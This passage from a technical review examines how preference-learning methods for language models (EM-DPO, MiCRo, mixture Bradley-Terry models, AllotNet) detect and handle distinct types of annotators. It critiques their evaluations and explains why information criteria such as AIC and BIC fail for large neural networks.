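| Community Alignment | 3,196 | — | — | Only with identifiers |
| HelpSteer2 and RPR, as prepared for MiCRo | — | — | No | No |
| Country polls for EM-DPO | 1,500 simulated | 32 | Yes | Yes |
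| Personality phrases for EM-DPO | simulated | 1 | One answer each | No |

PRISM is the safest choice of the three MixDPO datasets, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* has already matched scores that the same PRISM annotators gave to different prompts. Even with annotator identifiers, Anthropic HH could support at most three classes, because it has only 115 annotators and the rule of thumb is 30 respondents per segment, however many comparisons each person made. Community Alignment has more room for small classes, although its 3,196 annotators are spread over several languages.

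### EM-DPO and classes of annotators

EM-DPO, the algorithm that Chidambaram and colleagues tested on two- and three-way choices, applies the EM algorithm to language models. Like ordinary DPO, it uses implied rewards instead of a separate reward model. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Make one copy of the starting language model for each class, and give the classes equal shares.
2. For each annotator and class q, calculate the posterior membership probability γ_iq from all of the annotator's choices, with copy q supplying the choice probabilities. This is the annotator's membership weight.
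3. Set each class's share to the average of its membership weights.
4. Train every copy on everybody's comparisons, weighting each annotator's comparisons by γ_iq. Then return to step 2.

The weight γ_iq is set per annotator, so it is the same for all of that person's comparisons. EM can't separate classes that start out identical, so it is initialized from a rough clustering of annotators.

Linking an annotator's comparisons makes it much easier to tell which class the annotator belongs to. Suppose the copy for the first class gives each of the annotator's choices a probability of 60%, and the copy for the second gives each 50%. After one comparison, the odds that the annotator belongs to the first class are 1.2 to 1. After 32 comparisons, they are about 340 to 1.

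Those odds are trustworthy only if the 60% reflects the annotator's tastes. Suppose we divide people with identical tastes into two random groups and train a copy on each. If each copy memorizes a little of its own group's answers, it could easily give them 60% probability while the other copy gives them 50%. Step 2 would then assign everybody to their random group with near certainty. A network has plenty of capacity to memorize answers, whereas a small logit has little. One remedy is to compute each annotator's weights from comparisons that the copies were not trained on.

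Chidambaram and colleagues used copies of Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and ran five rounds of EM. Their larger test simulated 1,500 annotators from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. For each of 32 questions, the simulation drew an annotator's chosen answer from their country's poll results and picked another answer at random as the rejected one. The table gives simple averages over the four countries.

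| | Single DPO model | EM-DPO, four classes | True countries known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 73.0% | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Average gap in implied reward | 1.03 | 1.38 | 1.11 |

EM-DPO hardly improves accuracy on this dataset, but knowing every annotator's country hardly improves it either, so a mixture has little to gain here. EM-DPO does produce a larger gap in implied reward between chosen and rejected answers than models trained on the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithm found structure within countries, but a simpler explanation is that its implied rewards are on a larger scale, as with MixDPO's subgroup results.

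The evaluation was also lenient. The test questions were rewordings of questions in the training data, and for each country the researchers used whichever of the four models scored best on that country's test data. Neither measure shows how many annotators were placed in a class with others from their country.

The researchers chose the number of classes by looking at the reward gap on validation data from each known group. The gap peaked at four classes or rose only slightly beyond four, while accuracy showed no trend. They used four classes for both datasets, although the personality data had only three types. A developer with real annotators couldn't repeat this procedure, because they wouldn't know which validation data came from which group.

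### MiCRo and weights that depend on the prompt

MiCRo mixes reward models separately for each comparison:

P(y preferred to y′) = Σ_k w_k(x) / (1 + exp(−(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y′))))

A small network called a router takes the prompt x as input and outputs the weights w_k(x). The likelihood multiplies the resulting probability over all comparisons, with no term for the annotator. In effect, a new class is drawn for each comparison, as in the incorrect railway model that averaged over classes separately for each ticket.

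Shen and colleagues kept a reward model with three billion parameters frozen and trained only the router and one linear scoring layer, or head, per class. In a later stage, they added to each prompt a description of what the user wanted and adjusted the router with 50 labeled examples per attribute. They used 23,500 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which rates responses on five attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and 5,800 from RPR, which has nine attributes such as clarity and humor. The mixtures had five and ten heads.

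| Average accuracy across attributes | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best head per attribute | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo with adjusted router | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| MiCRo, best head per attribute | 81.1% | 92.1% |

The head in the rows labeled "best head" was chosen using the test data, so those rows show what the heads learned, not the accuracy a user would get. Picking the best of ten heads considerably raises the score by itself. On RPR, it gave an ordinary ensemble, whose heads are all trained to fit the same comparisons, a ten-point gain over the single model. MiCRo's heads gained another 16 points, which is good evidence that they had specialized. Much of that gain on RPR disappears when the router chooses the weights. MiCRo also did slightly better than a single model when the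 training and test data came from different sources: 81.3% against 77.5% after training on HelpSteer2, and 81.1% against 80.0% after training on a larger collection of about 700,000 comparisons.

Shen and colleagues support the mixture with a theorem that a single Bradley-Terry model has an error no amount of data can remove when the population contains several groups. The proof uses only the fact that the model gives each pair one probability. A mixture without information about who is answering does the same, so the bound also applies to it. Suppose half of annotators prefer the first response 90% of the time and half prefer it 10% of the time. The single model and the mixture both predict 50%, with an average log loss of 0.69. A model given each annotator's group would have a loss of 0.33. To reduce its loss toward 0.33, the mixture needs information about the annotator's group, such as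 the annotator's other answers.

### Types of people or types of question

MiCRo's heads represent types of question about the responses. Its training data contain a separate comparison for each attribute on which two responses differ, so if one response is more accurate and the other is funnier, the same pair can appear twice with opposite winners. The mixture has to account for these conflicting labels, which result from differences in the question asked rather than in the person who answered it.

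The ten heads trained on RPR also represent far fewer than ten tastes. Three of them chose the better response more than 90% of the time for clarity, scientific rigor and factual accuracy, but at most 33% of the time for creativity. Six had the opposite pattern, with at most 38% on clarity and at least 71% on creativity. Only one did well on both clarity and humor. Treating each head as a separate group would therefore count near-duplicates. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated.

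Prompt-dependent weights could capture types of people, but only if the prompt helps predict the annotator's type. Suppose half of annotators want blunt answers to everything and half want gentle ones, and the developer assigns prompts at random. Then the right weights are 50-50 for every prompt, and the router has nothing to learn. Suppose instead that everyone wants blunt answers about code and gentle ones about grief. The router can learn this perfectly, even though the annotators all agree. If annotators write their own prompts, weights that vary by prompt could reflect differences between people, between topics, or both, because programmers may ask more about code and also have different tastes.

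A developer with annotator identifiers can allow for both kinds of variation:

L_i = Σ_q π_q Π_t Σ_k w_qk(x_t) P(y_t | r_k)

Here each class of people has its own router over a shared set of heads. A simple check before fitting such an elaborate model is to estimate each annotator's class from comparisons on one topic and test whether it helps predict the same person's choices on another. If class membership estimated from coding prompts does not help predict choices on grief prompts, the classes are not types of people that are useful for personalization.

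### Why information criteria stop working

For neural networks, an information criterion's penalty far exceeds any improvement in fit. If 1,500 annotators make 100,000 comparisons in total, a model that gives every choice a probability of 50% has a deviance (−2 ln L) of 200,000 × ln 2, or about 139,000. Deviance can't fall below zero, so no model can improve on chance by more than that.

| What one more class adds | Parameters | AIC penalty | BIC penalty, N = 1,500 |
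|---|---|---|---|
| Ten taste coefficients and a share | 11 | 22 | 80 |
| A linear head on 4,096 features and a share | 4,097 | 8,194 | 30,000 |
| A small network | 1 million | 2 million | 7.3 million |
| A copy of a 7-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | 14 billion | 51 billion |

When each class has a million parameters, adding a second class would worsen both BIC and AIC, even if it made the predictions perfect. Selecting one class by either criterion is therefore no evidence that annotators agree. Even the one-class model would have a worse AIC than a coin flip, as would any reward model with more than about 69,000 parameters. Yet large reward models plainly predict new comparisons better than a coin flip does.

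The penalties fail for large networks because they use the number of parameters to measure how much the model can adapt to noise. In a small logit fitted by maximum likelihood, each parameter reduces the training deviance by a predictable amount. But a developer starts a large network from weights learned on other text, takes small training steps and stops early, so most of the weights barely move. Counting them all greatly exaggerates the model's flexibility for this dataset.

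### Replacements for counting parameters

The most direct replacement is the log-likelihood of held-out annotators, which is a fair test however many parameters a model has. The developer should train each model from several starting points, because two runs of the same network can differ more than a one-class model differs from a two-class model.

This test also needs a control, because averaging several networks often improves predictions even when there is only one taste to learn, since their errors partly cancel. To check for this, a developer can shuffle the annotator identifiers, so that each supposed person is a random collection of comparisons, and fit the mixture again. Any improvement that remains after shuffling does not come from lasting differences between people.

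Another approach is to give each class fewer parameters. MiCRo shares one frozen network among all its classes, which differ only in their linear heads. This at least makes AIC and BIC usable, since a linear head in the table would have to reduce the deviance by 8,194 under AIC or 30,000 under BIC, out of a possible 139,000. Shared features also make memorization harder and let a rare class benefit from everyone's data. Shen and colleagues found that too few heads hurt accuracy, while extra heads did little harm to the best head but made the router harder to train.

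The drawback of sharing a network is that classes can differ only along features the network has kept. If developers trained it on pooled comparisons, it may have lost the features people disagree about. A pooled reward model may discard a feature for political slant, just as a single logit gave the divisive quiet car a coefficient of zero. Using a network trained for general language, or fine-tuning a small part of the network for each class, reduces this risk.

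A developer can also replace the raw number of parameters with an effective number. For a linear head with a quadratic penalty on its weights, a standard definition is

effective parameters = Σ_j h_j / (h_j + λ)

where h_j is the curvature of the log-likelihood in direction j and λ is the strength of the penalty. Directions that the data determine well count as nearly one parameter, and directions that the penalty determines count as nearly zero. If λ is 1, and 50 of the 4,096 directions have a curvature of 99 while the rest have 0.01, the head has about 90 effective parameters. AIC's penalty falls from 8,194 to about 180. This is only a rough guide for a mixture, since it takes the memberships as known and so ignores the freedom to reassign people.

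The effective number of parameters is harder to calculate for a whole network, but it is easy to define. AIC's penalty, which is twice the number of parameters, estimates how much lower the deviance is on the training data than on new data of the same size. If the two deviances are 110,000 and 118,000, the gap is 8,000, so the effective number of parameters is 4,000. Measuring this gap requires new data, though, and a developer who has new data can compare the models on it directly.

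### Recovery tests with known answers

Researchers also test mixtures on simulated people whose classes they know, because good predictions don't show that the classes are real. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) did this on an unusually large scale. AllotNet models how people decide who should receive scarce humanitarian aid. It has eight vectors of taste coefficients, each covering 15 features, and a small network that mixes them according to a participant's characteristics. Nowak defined eight moral types, simulated 5.6 million survey sessions from them, and kept the true types out of the training.

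From 98 million usable choices, AllotNet ranked the seven criteria for giving aid in the right order. The simulation also included a bias toward people's own group, concentrated in a minority, and AllotNet traced it to one of the eight vectors. It recovered the types less completely. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.67. When each estimated class is labelled with its most common true type, 84% of sessions are classified correctly. Most of the errors came from two pairs of types that the model confused.

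The test made recovery easier than it would be with annotators. Nowak gave the model the true number of classes. The mixing network also received participants' response times, skip rates and confidence, which the simulation had set differently for each type. AllotNet could therefore identify types partly from this behavior, even where their moral choices were similar. Annotators who disagree about politeness may well skip questions equally often, in which case skip rates would not help to tell them apart.

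AllotNet also isn't quite a latent class logit. It averages the eight sets of tastes and then calculates a choice probability, whereas a latent class logit calculates a probability for each set and then averages the probabilities. If a participant is equally likely to have a coefficient of 2 or −2, AllotNet uses a coefficient of zero, so it treats someone with a strong preference in an unknown direction as indifferent. Its training loss scores each choice separately, so AllotNet does not use a person's earlier choices to update their class membership.

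At this scale, the information criteria have the opposite problem, because almost any small misfit would justify another type. A ninth type would add only 80 parameters, and BIC would favor it if the deviance, which is roughly 111 million, fell by more than about 1,240. Nowak has not trained AllotNet on real data. The real study will be far smaller, and he has registered a hierarchical Bayesian mixed logit as the comparison for it.

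Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, varied the difficulty instead. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models in which every component k also guesses at random with probability α_k:

P(i chosen over j) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))

where θ_ik is the score of item i in component k. Their simulations used one, two, three or five components, with correlations between the components' scores from 0 to 0.8 and average guessing rates from 5% to 90%. The method usually recovered the scores and shares, but it failed in two situations:

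- It failed when there were many components and their scores were highly correlated.
- It failed when guessing dominated, even with a single component.

With one component, the estimated scores in the paper's example matched the true ones almost perfectly. With five, the correlation was still 0.95, but the typical error rose from 0.01 to 0.31, and the estimates were least accurate for the smallest components. The paper reports faithful recovery for up to four components, but the simulations skipped four, so the results support this claim only up to three.

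Any two classes of annotators will agree about most pairs, because most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one and a clear answer to a muddled one. Heavy guessing is also common among annotators, and it makes preferences harder to measure. At a guessing rate of 90%, even the firmest preference produces a split of only 55 to 45, and measuring a mild preference takes about 90 times as many comparisons as at a rate of 5%. A developer can choose more pairs on which classes are likely to disagree and drop pairs that people answer inconsistently.

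Chawla and colleagues draw a new component for every comparison. This suits their main subject, the repeated choices of seven language models, which have no memory from one conversation to the next. But with 50 items, it reduces the data to 1,225 win rates, however often the researchers repeat each pair. Two equally large components with opposite scores could not be detected by this or any other method that ignores who answered.

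They also applied the model to human judgments about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. One component, with a weight of 59%, represented a preference for saving children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, represented a preference for saving doctors, executives and other high-status people over them. The weights are percentages of comparisons, so the 26% could come from a minority of people with unusual values or from a larger number who think differently about some of the dilemmas.

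In five-fold tests that held out whole pairs of items, the mixture predicted language models' choices as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases. Better prediction sometimes reflected confusion about a fact rather than a difference in values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of American cities, for example, two components placed Denver near the top and the largest one placed it 41st out of 50. Annotators can share misconceptions too, so before training a separate model for a class, a developer should check whether its members want something different or are wrong about the same things.

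### What happens when developers ignore the types

Most developers fit one model to all annotators. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), building on earlier work by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, shows that with enough data, DPO then ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward. In one of the paper's examples, three equally common types of annotator judge summaries of different lengths. The last column, calculated from the types' rewards, gives each length's probability of being preferred to a random one of the other two.

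| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins narrowly, although it has the lowest average reward and only type C prefers it, and only mildly. The strength of type A's preference for long summaries has little effect, because type A already chooses them almost every time and a stronger preference would add few wins.

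The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In another example, raising a third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a Pew survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car. The Borda count ranked a middling answer first, while the average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in the sampling changed the Borda winner.

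MiCRo's single reward model, trained on pooled RPR comparisons, chose the funnier response 88% of the time but the more factually accurate one only 42% of the time. Before filtering, the training set had about 3,300 comparisons on creativity, storytelling, linguistic creativity and humor, and about 2,000 on clarity, rigor and accuracy. The mix of questions may therefore have determined which taste the model learned.

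Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for everyone should maximize the average reward. Choices reveal each type's rewards only up to an arbitrary constant. Adding a large constant to type A's rewards would make a rule that helps the type with the lowest reward always favor type B, but it would not change a ranking by average reward. The average is still sensitive to scale, because a type that chooses more consistently has larger estimated rewards and so more influence.

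Chidambaram and colleagues prefer to minimize the largest regret, where regret is the reward a type loses by not having its own model. The arbitrary constants also cancel out of regret. In the country data, this approach reduced the largest regret to 1.73, from 3.18 with ordinary DPO, although the researchers measured regret using the rewards implied by their own estimated classes.

Developers cannot infer the average reward from anonymous comparisons, because the same overall split can come from many mild preferences or a few strong ones. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can be approximately corrected when each comparison comes with a second one from the same annotator. But even with an answer from every type on every pair, a DPO-style method that converges to the right model can use only the pairs on which all types agree. To use the rest, developers have to train and store separate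 reward models.
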